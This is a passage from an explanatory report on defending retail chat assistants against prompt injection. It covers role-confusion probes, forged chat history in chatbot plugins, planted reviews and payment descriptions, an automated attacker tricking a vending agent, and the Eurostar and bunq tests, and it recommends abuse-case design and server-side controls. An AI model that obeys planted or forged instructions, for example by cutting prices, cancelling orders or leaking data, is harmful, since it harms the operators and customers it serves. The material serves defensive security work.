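The researchers then examined four models using simple classifiers they call role probes, which read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model is assigning to each token. To train the probes, they wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles, so that only the markers could account for any difference. In a correctly marked conversation about gardening, one model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. It still scored 83% with all the markers removed, and 85% when the markers labelled everything as a user's message. In a larger test on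 200 real conversations, users' words marked as tool results scored between 76% and 88% as user text, depending on the model.

These scores predicted which attacks would work. Across 626 attempts with fake reasoning or its reworded version, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. The researchers also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file through text hidden in a web page. Success rose from 2% to 70% as the hidden command's score as user text increased. Simply stating that the command came from the user tended to raise this score.

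Cues other than style also mislead models. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a passage had come from a tool. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than imitation markers did, while Gemini 3.6 Flash fell for the markers but hardly ever for the content. Attacks that combined the two were very effective. In one set of agent tests, Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of malicious tasks when the user asked for them directly, and 29.7% when they arrived in a tool result disguised as a user's message. The disguised text had effectively gained the user's full authority, although the researchers had switched off the filtering that some real tools apply.

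Other experiments suggest that confusion about the speaker may not be the whole explanation. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) used classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a message presented a command as an instruction or as data. The classifiers scored about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when the formatting was misleading. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small models the role of a customer service agent and attacked them. In their main test model, a classifier could detect the attack from the first layer of the network onwards, but altering the model's internal state had little effect on compliance until much later layers. Alterations there reversed compliance in 77% to 92% of cases, but in only about 12% on two more varied collections of attacks.

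A model can therefore contain the information that an attack is under way and still comply. This makes it less likely that better recognition of roles alone would stop every override. It doesn't refute Ye and colleagues, since a classifier may find information that the model never uses.

### Long conversations and false premises

Many overrides involve no disguise. After an hour of chat, the operator's instructions may be a small part of the text that the model reads. Much of the rest is the assistant's own earlier replies, and models tend to stay consistent with what came before. The British shop's chatbot had already calculated discounts on an imaginary order when the customer moved on to a real one. If each request goes only slightly further than the last, there may be no single message that clearly conflicts with the rules. A user who can forge the chat history doesn't need a long conversation.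 Kaya and colleagues found that forgery made unintended behaviour, such as writing code, three to eight times as likely.

There is less direct evidence that length itself weakens the operator's instructions. Ye and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They found that their probes gave text lower scores as system text the further it was from the start of the input, and adding system markers made no difference. This may explain why models follow long system prompts less reliably, but they did not test long conversations.

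False premises work for another reason, which is that the hierarchy only ranks instructions and can't establish whether a claim is true. Suppose the lamp shop allows more than 10% off if a manager has approved it, and a customer falsely says that one has. The assistant then applies the operator's own rule to a false claim, and the text it can see may contain nothing that exposes the lie.

The assistant can't simply disbelieve customers, because honest ones also report things it can't see, such as a lamp that arrived broken. Training for helpfulness pushes it towards accepting what they say. Guo and colleagues describe a long-standing tension in which training a model to follow instructions can lead it to comply with malicious requests, while safety training can make it too cautious about harmless ones.

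Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, to attack an AI agent that ran a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red created a false premise by adding made-up details to a message so that it seemed to come from a trusted administrator. This got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

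### Keeping the letter of a rule

A customer can also defeat the purpose of a rule without lying or breaking the rule. Suppose the lamp shop uses the system prompt to instruct the assistant never to offer a discount of more than 10%. A customer asks for 10% off a $400 lamp for joining the mailing list, and the assistant agrees ($360). The customer then gets another 10% off as a first-time buyer ($324), and another 10% for paying today ($291.60). No single discount exceeds 10%, but the total reduction is 27.1%.

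The owner meant to limit the total, but each of these replies satisfies the operator's instruction as written. Under the exact rule in *IH-Challenge*, there is therefore no conflict, and the model should do what the customer asks. The owner could rewrite the rule to cover the total, but the customer could then ask for free delivery or a spare bulb. A capable model will often work out what the owner meant, but it is then relying on a guess about the rule's purpose, which the customer can dispute.

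A rule can also cover more than its writer intended. In one of Wallace and colleagues' tests, the system prompt banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked in Chinese for a reply in Chinese. The program that checked the replies would count Chinese characters as a breach, although the rule's writer probably meant to ban images such as smiley faces. The researchers say their attackers often exploited ambiguities like this.

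### Is the weakness permanent?

Ye and colleagues argue that current training mostly teaches models to recognise known attacks, so developers have to anticipate each new one. An experiment by Edelman and colleagues supports this. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers. Each copy did very well against new examples of the kind it had trained on, but training against the markers gave no protection against misleading content, and training against misleading content gave very little against the markers.

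Training has nearly eliminated some attacks. GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9% of fake-reasoning attacks in OpenAI's tests, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1, although Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as far from solved. Edelman and colleagues accept that training on suitable examples may entirely solve the kind of impersonation they studied, but they consider this solution brittle. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead change the network itself, adding a signal to every token that identifies its role. Edelman and colleagues report that such designs have improved resistance, but that their developers have not tested them against imitation markers.

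Confusion about who is speaking is therefore probably not permanent. The input always contains the information needed to identify the speaker, and even a small network could find it. David C's argument is stronger for prompt injection as a whole. A model that identified every speaker correctly could still act on a false story about a manager or grant three discounts in a row, as a new shop employee might. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection for every possible input, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for a model's judgement.

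Training can still make failures rare, but whether they are rare enough depends on how much harm each one does. Suppose the lamp shop's assistant receives 5,000 attempts at manipulation a month and gives way to one in a thousand, or about five. The shop can ignore five poems, but five refunds on $400 lamps would cost it $2,000, and more if the people who succeeded try again or tell others how. David C advises that a language model may not be suitable for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

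## What does it mean to design for abuse first, and why is it recommended?

Designing for abuse first means working out how hostile users could exploit a planned feature, and how much harm they could do, before committing to build it. The operator assumes, as David C advises, that some attacks on the model will succeed, and asks what an attacker could gain from them. Software engineers developed the method around 2000, long before companies put language models on their websites.

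### Abuse cases and misuse cases

Developers often plan what software should do by writing use cases, each describing one complete interaction, such as a customer taking cash from a machine. In *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, McDermott and Fox (1999) proposed a counterpart called an abuse case. They defined it as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, one of the actors or someone else with a stake in it. They wanted developers without security training to be able to write abuse cases, and the developers' customers to be able to understand them.

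The definition requires actual harm. In McDermott and Fox's example, obtaining a secret encryption key is not an abuse case, but using it to read a message or posting it on a public website is. By the same test, a visitor who gets the lamp shop's assistant to recite its system prompt hasn't yet completed an abuse case, but would if the prompt contained a staff discount code and the visitor used it.

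An abuse case also describes the abuser's resources, skills and goals. McDermott and Fox were planning an online laboratory where students would practise attacks and defences. They imagined a "script kiddie" who relied on other people's tools and would spend about 24 hours on a break-in, and a professional who had an organisation's backing and might spend 90 days. A short encryption key might keep out the script kiddie but not the professional.

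The developers then try to refute each abuse case by showing, through argument or testing, that the abuser described could not carry it out. They can spend more of their security budget on the cases that matter most. If they can't refute a case, the customer has to choose between changing the feature and accepting the risk.

Sindre and Opdahl (2000) developed a similar idea, which they called misuse cases, in *Eliciting Security Requirements by Misuse Cases*. Their follow-up paper, *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, gives the example of an online shop that a "crook" can overload by repeatedly registering as a customer. This abuse uses a normal function of the site, as most abuse of a chat assistant does. Sindre and Opdahl's misuse-case template has a field for the worst outcome if the misuse succeeds.

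Designing for abuse first still begins with what the product is for. Sindre and Opdahl advise starting with the services that honest users want, because "if there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse". Starting from a planned feature also keeps the search for threats manageable. But designers should identify the threats before they make a final decision on the feature. If a useful but inessential function makes a dangerous misuse possible, they should weigh its usefulness against the protection it will need, and it may be wise to drop it.

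### What Microsoft failed to foresee with Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at young Americans, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within about a day because users had got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised on the company's blog two days after the launch. He wrote that Microsoft had run user studies and stress tests and had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked the particular attack that a coordinated group of users carried out. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which Lee said had about 40 million users, but that experience had not prepared the company for what happened with Tay.

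Lee did not explain the attack in detail. News reports at the time pointed to a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, although Tay wrote some of the offensive messages without it.

By Lee's account, Microsoft did consider abuse before releasing Tay and still missed something, though Tay is often treated as a case of a company that never considered it. A list of expected attacks will always have gaps. Microsoft might have done better to start from the outcome, a hateful message published under its own name, and ask how to block such a message however a user produced it. That is easy to say in hindsight, but a team could have predicted the outcome without predicting the method, and a function that repeats strangers' words in public makes that outcome very easy to reach.

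### What current guidance asks of operators

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a new top ten for language model applications in August 2026. OWASP (2026) describes it as the work of hundreds of experts. Prompt injection ranks first and disclosure of sensitive information second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires, rose from sixth to third.

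OWASP's main advice on prompt injection is close to David C's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP tells designers to assume someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security company Invicti, quotes a shorter version, which is to build the system so that "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks". It also quotes advice to treat nothing in the model's hidden instructions as secret, so the lamp shop should keep staff discount codes out of the system prompt.

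The US standards agency NIST published a profile of generative AI risks in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile covers twelve kinds of risk, including false answers and breaches of privacy, and lists prompt injection under information security. The actions it suggests to organisations are voluntary.

The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is more specific about who should do what. It uses "shall" for its requirements and "should" for its recommendations. Among other things, operators shall:

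- document, as part of deciding whether to create an AI system, the problem it is meant to solve, its security risks and how they will reduce them
- design the system to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures
- give it only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess the risk of those permissions
- analyse threats, and do so again when they add or change a setting
- test the system before release, and keep logs of what it and its users do.

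The code's closest provision to designing for abuse first is its requirement to document risks before deciding whether to build. The code also requires a written inventory of the system's parts, but it only recommends using independent security testers.

The code of practice was written for organisations like the lamp shop. The government-commissioned *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, by Sotiropoulos, includes a scenario in which a small retailer's chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. The guide formally excludes misuse of AI systems from its scope, though Sotiropoulos notes that measures such as rate limits and monitoring can reduce it. An operator that follows the guide closely may therefore still have to work out for itself how to handle people who use its chatbot to get free code.

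ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into an international specification and then a European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) gives 8 December 2025 as the standard's adoption date and 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national standards bodies to publish or endorse it. The standard has the same 13 principles as the code, grouped by stage from design to disposal.

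### What is law and what is advice

An operator doesn't break the law merely by ignoring any of these documents. The UK government (2025) calls its code voluntary. The code uses "shall" for what an operator must do to claim compliance, and failing to do it carries no penalty by itself. A contract can make the requirements binding, for example if a large retailer requires its chatbot supplier to meet the ETSI standard.

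ETSI's *A world first* (2026) adds that the standard can help companies implement the cybersecurity provisions of the EU's AI Act, particularly for high-risk systems. High-risk systems are mostly those used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, so a shop's support assistant would not normally be one.

The lamp shop's legal duties come mainly from laws that apply whether or not it uses AI. According to the CMA's guidance, consumer law makes the shop responsible for what its assistant tells customers. In the EU and the UK, data protection law requires the shop to secure customers' personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, and often to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours. Sotiropoulos warns that following the code is not a substitute for complying with such laws.

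Data protection law allows an organisation to consider the cost of a security measure and the likelihood and severity of the harm, so it doesn't require perfect security. A written abuse case records that reasoning, which would help the shop explain its choices to a regulator after a breach.

### The argument for starting with the worst outcome

Designing for abuse first is recommended because the operator of a chat assistant can't list the possible inputs in advance, and because some attempts to manipulate the model will succeed. Customers can write anything in any language, and may spread one request over an entire conversation.

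The operator can, however, list what the assistant can do. A lamp assistant without tools can only produce text, so the worst outcomes are things it might write. One that can issue refunds can also give away money. There may be endless ways to ask for a refund, but every refund has to go through the same function. The operator can therefore ask what would happen if a hostile customer controlled every call to that function, and decide whether it is still worth having.

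Suppose the lamp shop receives 400 genuine refund requests a month and would save $2.50 of staff time on each by letting the assistant handle it, or $1,000 a month in total. The five wrongful refunds on $400 lamps in the earlier example would cost $2,000.

The shop could instead let the assistant refund no more than $40 per order and send larger requests to staff. If 300 of the 400 genuine requests are for $40 or less, the saving falls to $750, but five wrongful refunds cost at most $200. The shop still saves money as long as there are no more than 18 wrongful refunds a month.

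That may be too optimistic, because a method that works can spread. If 1,000 people copied it in a month, the shop could lose $400,000 without the $40 limit and $40,000 with it. A limit on the monthly total would cap the loss. If genuine small refunds average $25 each, they come to $7,500 a month, so a total limit of $10,000 would leave room for them. The shop can set that limit without knowing how the 1,000 people would persuade the assistant.

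### Five abuse cases for a retailer's assistant

The table applies the method to a version of the lamp shop's assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. Customers must log in before using either function. The third column gives the worst result if the shop does nothing, and the last gives the risk that remains after the control is in place.

| Abuser | Goal | Worst result | Control | Test of the control | Remaining risk |
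|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer with a few days to spare | Free use of the model for coding | A $30,000 bill in one month, if the tool spreads to 50 people | Token limits per visitor and a daily spending limit for the whole service | Run a program that exceeds both limits and check that spending stops | The abuser can use up the daily limit and leave customers without an assistant |
| Customer with a real order and a false story | A refund that is not owed | The shop refunds every order the customer has placed, and others copy the method | The refund function allows $40 per order and $10,000 a month in total, paid only to the original card | Send the function requests that break each limit, without going through the model | False claims for less than $40, and false stories that persuade staff |
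| Fraudster with a program and a list of order numbers | Other people's names and addresses | The fraudster copies the records of every customer | The lookup function takes the customer's identity from the login and returns only that customer's orders | Log in as one test customer and request another's orders | Stolen passwords, and mistakes in the login system |
| Scammer who posts product reviews | Shoppers' card details | The assistant sends shoppers to a fake payment page | The server leaves reviews out of the model's input and removes links to other sites from replies | Post a harmless marked review and check the model's input, then check that an outside link never reaches the browser | False statements in text from suppliers, which the assistant still reads |
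| Bargain hunter with an hour to spend | A written promise of a large discount | The shop has to honour the promise, and screenshots bring more people asking for it | The assistant can quote only current offers, and the checkout accepts only codes the shop has issued | Have testers bargain for hours, count the unauthorised offers, and try any invented codes | A plausible offer of 15% that the shop ought to honour |

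McDermott and Fox would also want to know the least privilege each abuser needs. The customer with the false story needs only an ordinary account, so a stronger login would not stop them. The fraudster shouldn't be able to see other people's orders, so the login is the right place to stop them.

Most of these controls work whatever a user persuades the model to say. This follows the advice in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) that the systems carrying out an action, rather than the model, should check whether it is allowed. A rule in the system prompt against refunds above $40 would probably deter casual visitors, but it would not rule out the abuse case of a customer prepared to try fifty different stories.

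OWASP also recommends asking the user to approve certain actions, such as posting to social media. This helps if a planted review has led the assistant to attempt something the shopper never wanted. But a customer who wants an improper refund would approve it, so in that case the shop needs approval from its own staff.

The bargain hunter is the hardest of the five to defend against, because the assistant can cause harm just by what it says, without running a function. The checkout can reject an invented code, but the customer has already seen the promise. The shop could show prices and discounts only in fixed text that the model can't edit, but the model might still describe an offer wrongly in the sentence next to it. The test in that row therefore has to count failures, while the tests of the refund limits should pass every time.

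### Is it worth the cost?

Small operators can reasonably complain that the guidance is a lot of work to follow. Besides the measures listed above, the UK government's code includes staff training, an incident plan, a recovery plan and a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The code lets operators consider cost and their tolerance for risk when choosing controls, but a shop with three employees would still struggle to do everything in it. If the shop uses a plugin, it may also be unable to fix faults it finds in the software.

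Such a shop can get much of the benefit from a shorter exercise. Writing a table like the one above might take an afternoon, and the easiest control is often to leave a feature out. An assistant that answers questions about lamps and links to the ordinary order page needs no access to customer records, so it can't give away anyone's address. The main remaining risks would be the cost of free use and what the assistant promises customers. A spending limit deals with most of that cost.

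Honest customers may get worse service. In the example above, the $40 limit sends 100 genuine customers a month to a member of staff, and some of them will wait until the next day for an answer the assistant could have given in seconds. Dropping order lookup from the assistant would inconvenience every customer who wants to track an order. Stricter word filters would risk over-refusals like the one at Virgin Money.

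An operator can reduce this burden on honest customers by restricting what the assistant can do before restricting what it can say. Few honest customers will notice that the lookup function can't show them other people's orders, but many would notice if the assistant treated every complaint as possible fraud. When the two aims conflict, as with the refund limit, the operator should compare the delay to honest customers with the money the limit saves. A shop that receives very few false claims might sensibly raise its limit to $100.

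Critics can also argue that operators will waste effort on imagined threats, and OWASP's own figures partly support this. For the 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 reported incidents involving language models, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners made up three quarters of each risk's score and the incident data one quarter. Prompt injection came first because practitioners voted it first, but on the incident data alone it would have fallen out of the top ten.

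OWASP explains the gap by arguing that security teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks end up in public databases. The count could also be low because there are fewer serious attackers than practitioners fear, or because the databases miss incidents. They record software vulnerabilities, and a shop whose assistant gave away a discount has little reason to report it there. All three explanations fit the low count, so it is weak evidence both for and against the threat.

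The same data shows a larger gap in the opposite direction for misinformation. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incident record. Moffatt's case, for example, involved no attacker. An operator that thinks only about hostile users could easily overlook such failures, which may be more common. Checks on the assistant's answers about refunds and safety belong in the same plan.

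### Ranking by harm and likelihood

Operators can avoid spending too much on imagined threats by ranking them. McDermott and Fox warned that including possible but unlikely abuse cases can leave a team with too many, though they also urged caution before discarding any. Sindre and Opdahl suggested multiplying the likelihood of each misuse by the loss it would cause, then comparing the result with the cost of preventing that misuse.

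Suppose the lamp shop expects 20 unauthorised discounts of $20 each month, or $4,800 a year. It estimates a 5% chance each year of a $30,000 coding bill, an expected loss of $1,500, and a 1% chance of losing its customer records at a cost of $200,000, an expected loss of $2,000. On these figures, the shop would address the discounts first because they have the largest expected loss.

But the shop should still fix the order lookup before the discounts. It could survive $4,800 of discounts spread over a year and might not survive a loss of $200,000. The data breach would also harm customers, and the shop's own loss may not include that harm. Tying lookups to the login is also a fairly simple change, while making a model bargain reliably is not. Expected loss is a useful starting point, but the operator should also consider the worst single outcome, who bears it and how easily it can be prevented.

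The likelihoods in such a ranking are mostly guesses. If the chance of losing the records were 3% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be $6,000 and the ranking would change. Attackers also respond to what others publish, so an unlikely threat may become common within two months, as Chipotle found when a developer released a coding tool built on its bot. Sindre and Opdahl anticipated this problem. An operator that has written down why it chose a cheap, weak defence can find that decision when someone publishes instructions for the attack.

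### Does anticipating abuse reduce incidents?

Research on misuse cases offers limited evidence on whether they reduce successful attacks. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases* (2005), a master's thesis, followed one software team as it tried the method, using workshops and interviews to judge how usable and effective it was. A study of one team can show whether developers find the method practical, but showing a fall in successful attacks would require following many teams for a long time. *Combining Misuse Cases with Attack Trees and Security Activity Models* says that using misuse cases is "believed to increase security awareness". That might lead to fewer incidents, but greater awareness alone doesn't show that it does.

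Comparing companies would be difficult even with good records. Companies that write abuse cases probably also have better engineers and larger security budgets, so fewer incidents would not prove that the abuse cases were responsible. They may also detect more attacks, which would make their record look worse.

The British shop's case, if the story is true, is a small piece of evidence. Its checkout would have rejected the invented code for an 80% discount however the customer had argued with the chatbot. But this may be because ordinary shop software rejects invalid codes, not because anyone had anticipated problems with chatbots.

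The better reason to expect fewer serious incidents is how the controls work. If the lookup function can return only the logged-in customer's orders and has no bugs, no message to the model can make it return anyone else's. An operator can check this directly without waiting for attack statistics. However, these controls protect only against outcomes that someone thought to list, and Microsoft left one off its list for Tay.

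## How can the surrounding software limit what a manipulated model can do?

The most effective limit is to give the model no authority that its current user lacks, so that persuading it gains the user nothing. Suppose the lamp shop's website already lets logged-in customers cancel their own orders before dispatch. If the assistant can cancel only those orders, a customer who tricks it into cancelling one has done nothing they couldn't already do on the website.

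Security engineers call this principle least privilege. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* lists it among the recommendations of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). David C warns in the NCSC post that when a model can call tools, an attacker can use prompt injection to do anything they could do with direct access to those tools.

However, least privilege has gaps. An assistant that issues refunds has a power its user lacks. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares such an assistant to a human support worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Both often deal with people who may mislead them, so both need limits on what they can do. Least privilege also doesn't protect a customer from instructions that someone else has planted, because the assistant then misuses the customer's own authority.

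### Forged conversations

The surrounding software must also keep the operator's instructions separate from the visitor's text. Kaya and colleagues found that many chatbot plugins failed to do this. Eight plugins, used on about 8,000 websites, accepted chat history from the browser without checking it. Seven of them also accepted new system messages, so a visitor could add instructions with the same priority as the operator's. None of the eight showed the forged messages in the operator's dashboard.

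The researchers simulated a shop chatbot that sold water bottles and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to measure the effect. They used three system prompts modelled on live ones. The basic prompt told the chatbot to act as a sales agent, the hardened one also forbade tasks unrelated to the chatbot's role, and the specific one added a ban on writing code. The researchers tried each attack ten times on each model. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded. Only OpenAI's five models accepted extra system messages, so the last column covers only those.

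| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Ordinary user message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the chatbot to write code | Basic | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| | Hardened | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| | Specific | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Extract the system prompt | Basic | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| | Hardened | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| | Specific | 1% | 42% | 60% |
| Misuse a tool that notifies staff | Basic | 37% | 48% | 30% |
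| | Hardened | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| | Specific | 37% | 71% | 60% |

The hardened prompts stopped every request for code that came in an ordinary user message, but forged messages still got code from some models even when the prompt specifically banned it. Hardening did not protect the notification tool, which the attacker tried to use to post a malicious link where the whole company would see it. The 37% average reflects a sharp split between models, as all three Google models and one of Anthropic's did what the attacker wanted every time in response to ordinary user messages, while the other seven hardly ever did. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison between columns is a better guide to current systems than the rates themselves.

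The researchers then had a model rewrite the tool's instructions to include rules against misuse, such as using only the channel the operator had chosen. This cut the success rate by 40 to 75%. An operator could do better by fixing the channel in code, so the model could not choose it.

The simplest way to prevent forgery is to keep the conversation on the server, which accepts only the newest message from the browser and always labels it as the user's. Visitors then cannot forge the assistant's or the operator's words. They can still write anything in their own messages, so the risks in the "ordinary user message" column remain.

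Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The most popular plugin, which was on about 7,600 sites by April 2025, moved its message handling to the server by December and adopted hardened prompts that forbid coding. The maker of the second most popular only added a warning to the logs, saying that some workflows relied on modifying messages. The researchers reported no fix for the other six.

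### Eurostar's unchecked messages

A server can also let the browser hold the history if it signs every message and checks every signature. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes a test of the train operator's website assistant by Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners. The browser sent the whole conversation with each turn. Each message that passed the guardrail received a signature, but the server checked only the signature on the latest message. Donald could therefore alter earlier messages, end with a harmless one, and have the model read the altered messages as trusted context.

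This let Donald extract the system prompt and the name of the model. Donald also got the assistant to reply with HTML, the code that describes a web page, which the chat window displayed without removing anything dangerous. The server accepted invented conversation numbers. Donald thought an attacker might be able to combine these flaws to run code in another customer's chat, but did not test this.

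Pen Test Partners then had trouble reporting its findings. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* says that the firm wrote to Eurostar's published address on 11 June 2025 and again a week later, but got no answer. After nearly a month it contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn, who told it to use the reporting programme it had already used. Eurostar had since changed that programme and could find no record of the report.

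SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) adds that, according to the firm, a Eurostar security executive suggested that the firm's persistence could look like blackmail. Donald replied that blackmail requires a threat and that the firm had made none. Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the first email. It fixed the flaws, although Donald said the firm still didn't know whether every fix was complete.

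### What counts as a vulnerability?

Eurostar told City AM that the assistant had no access to other systems and that a login protected all customer data. Some security practitioners concluded that most of Donald's findings were not vulnerabilities, which they defined as flaws that let an attacker cross a security boundary and cause demonstrable harm. Bypassing the guardrail of a help bot that has no tools only lets a visitor send different text to the model. A leaked system prompt also does little damage, and Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own consumer apps. These critics accepted only the unsafe display of HTML as a security bug, and considered it minor because Donald had shown it working only in the tester's own browser.

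Whether a bypass is serious depends on what the operator relies on the guardrail to protect. The critics are right that Donald showed little harm, and Donald agreed that the attack exposed no other customer's data. But their argument holds only while the assistant has no useful powers, and operators are adding tools quickly. If Eurostar later connected the same assistant to bookings and relied on the guardrail alone to keep strangers out of them, the unchecked history would matter a great deal. It would matter much less if the booking system checked the login itself.

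Nobody in the dispute defended how the chat window displayed replies. A safe window shows the model's output as plain text, or allows only simple formatting and links to approved sites. Without this protection, code in a reply may run and steal the cookie that keeps a customer logged in. Willing mentions that a short prompt made Lenovo's assistant leak such cookies.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that displaying an image can send a request to another website. If a manipulated assistant puts a customer's details in the image's address, the browser sends them to that website without the customer clicking anything. Blocking outside images prevents this, but displaying output safely can't stop a customer from believing a false statement.

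A leaked system prompt does less harm if the operator has followed OWASP's advice to keep secrets out of it. When Kaya and colleagues tested 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin, asking for the prompt worked on 1% of them, while forged messages worked on more than half. Four other plugins exposed the prompt in plain text without any attack. One plugin sent the site owner's OpenAI key to visitors' browsers, where anyone could copy it and spend the owner's credit. A prompt without codes or keys can still reveal the shop's rules to someone looking for loopholes, but knowing that discounts stop at 10% doesn't help that person get a larger one.

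### Text written by strangers

Keeping the history on the server doesn't protect against hostile text that the server fetches. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could automatically collect text from the operator's website, and they did not distinguish the shop's text from its customers'. Of the 100 shops that Kaya and colleagues sampled, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers could detect the problem only at these 36 shops, and they found 13 of them exposed. They probably missed some, because they asked each chatbot no more than five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers.

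Seven plugins put the collected text into system messages, which gave a reviewer's words the same authority as the operator's instructions. Only one used the tool role, which has less authority. In the simulated water bottle shop, a planted comment was meant to make the chatbot search the web for a rival brand and show the results. Averaged across the 11 models, this attack succeeded in 28 to 41% of attempts when the software added the page to the system prompt, depending on the prompt and on whether tags marked the text as data. It succeeded in 6 to 13% of attempts when the software used the tool role.

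Giving the text the right role therefore prevents many attacks at almost no cost, but an operator that can't accept the remaining risk should leave the text out. The researchers built a tool that uses a model to find the parts of a page that customers wrote. It found them correctly on 30 pages from ten shops, with one false alarm, for about five cents a page. Leaving reviews out makes the assistant less useful to honest customers, since it can no longer tell them whether buyers found a lamp bright enough to read by. The makers of the two most popular plugins knew about the risk from collected text but had done nothing to reduce it.

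Strangers can also write in places that don't look public. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on the assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers transferred €0.02 to an account and put instructions in the payment description. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a fake request from the bank to confirm the customer's identity. Bunq's guardrails missed the description because it looked too much like that of an ordinary payment.

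The assistant could be dangerous even without permission to move money, because it could mislead someone who had that permission. The testers discussed fixes with bunq, including withholding unnecessary transaction fields from the model, restricting links and monitoring for odd replies. The testers work for Blue41, the security company that bunq used, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. Still, withholding a field is ordinary software work. It can't fully solve the problem, because a customer who asks what a payment was for needs to see the description.

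### Identity, refunds and approval

The assistant should never decide who a customer is. If it accepts a tracking number as proof of identity, anyone who guesses the next number in the sequence may get a stranger's address. The server should take the customer's identity from the login and add it to every lookup, as in the retailer's abuse cases, without letting the model change it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest either asking for credentials when the model attempts an action such as a return, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session.

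That check can't stop an attacker from using planted text to manipulate the model during an honest customer's session. For example, a hotel's description might contain an instruction for a booking assistant to choose the most expensive suite, and the check would allow the booking because the customer is entitled to make it.

The function that pays refunds should enforce the limits on them. If it only rejects single payments above $40, a customer can ask for ten $40 refunds on a $400 lamp. The function should instead find the order, confirm who bought it, add up any earlier refunds and work out how much it may still pay, ignoring any higher amount the model proposes. False claims below the limit will still succeed.

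Larger claims can go to a member of staff. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that people who find approval requests annoying stop reading them. With the $40 limit in the earlier example, the lamp shop's staff review 100 requests a month, or about five per working day, which is few enough to check properly. The reviewer should see the order record and the customer's own messages as well as the assistant's summary, because a customer who has misled the assistant has also influenced the summary.

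### Design patterns for agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also propose ways to arrange the model and its tools so that manipulation has less effect. Their guiding rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, but think an agent built for a single job can. They describe six patterns:

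- Action-selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results.
- Plan-then-execute: the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text.
- Map-reduce: a separate model call reads each document alone and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which the system then combines with the others.
- Dual LLM: one model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while another reads that text but has no tools.
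- Code-then-execute: the model writes a program for the task, and the program then processes the untrusted data.
- Context minimisation: the software deletes the customer's message after the model has turned it into a request, and the model writes its reply without seeing the message again.

Most of these designs are meant to protect an honest user from text planted elsewhere. In a public chat window the user may be the attacker, so for a customer service chatbot the researchers recommend the action-selector and context-minimisation designs. In their example, a customer asks for a quote on a car and tries to talk the chatbot into a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database search for current offers. The software then deletes the message and the model writes its answer from the offers alone, so the customer's argument can't persuade it at this step.

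Both patterns make the assistant less flexible. An action-selector rejects honest requests that nobody anticipated. With context minimisation, the reply can't reflect details left out of the search, such as the customer's wish for a simple explanation. The search request could also carry an instruction if the language model can write it in ordinary sentences. Restricting the request to fixed fields, such as product model and price range, prevents this.

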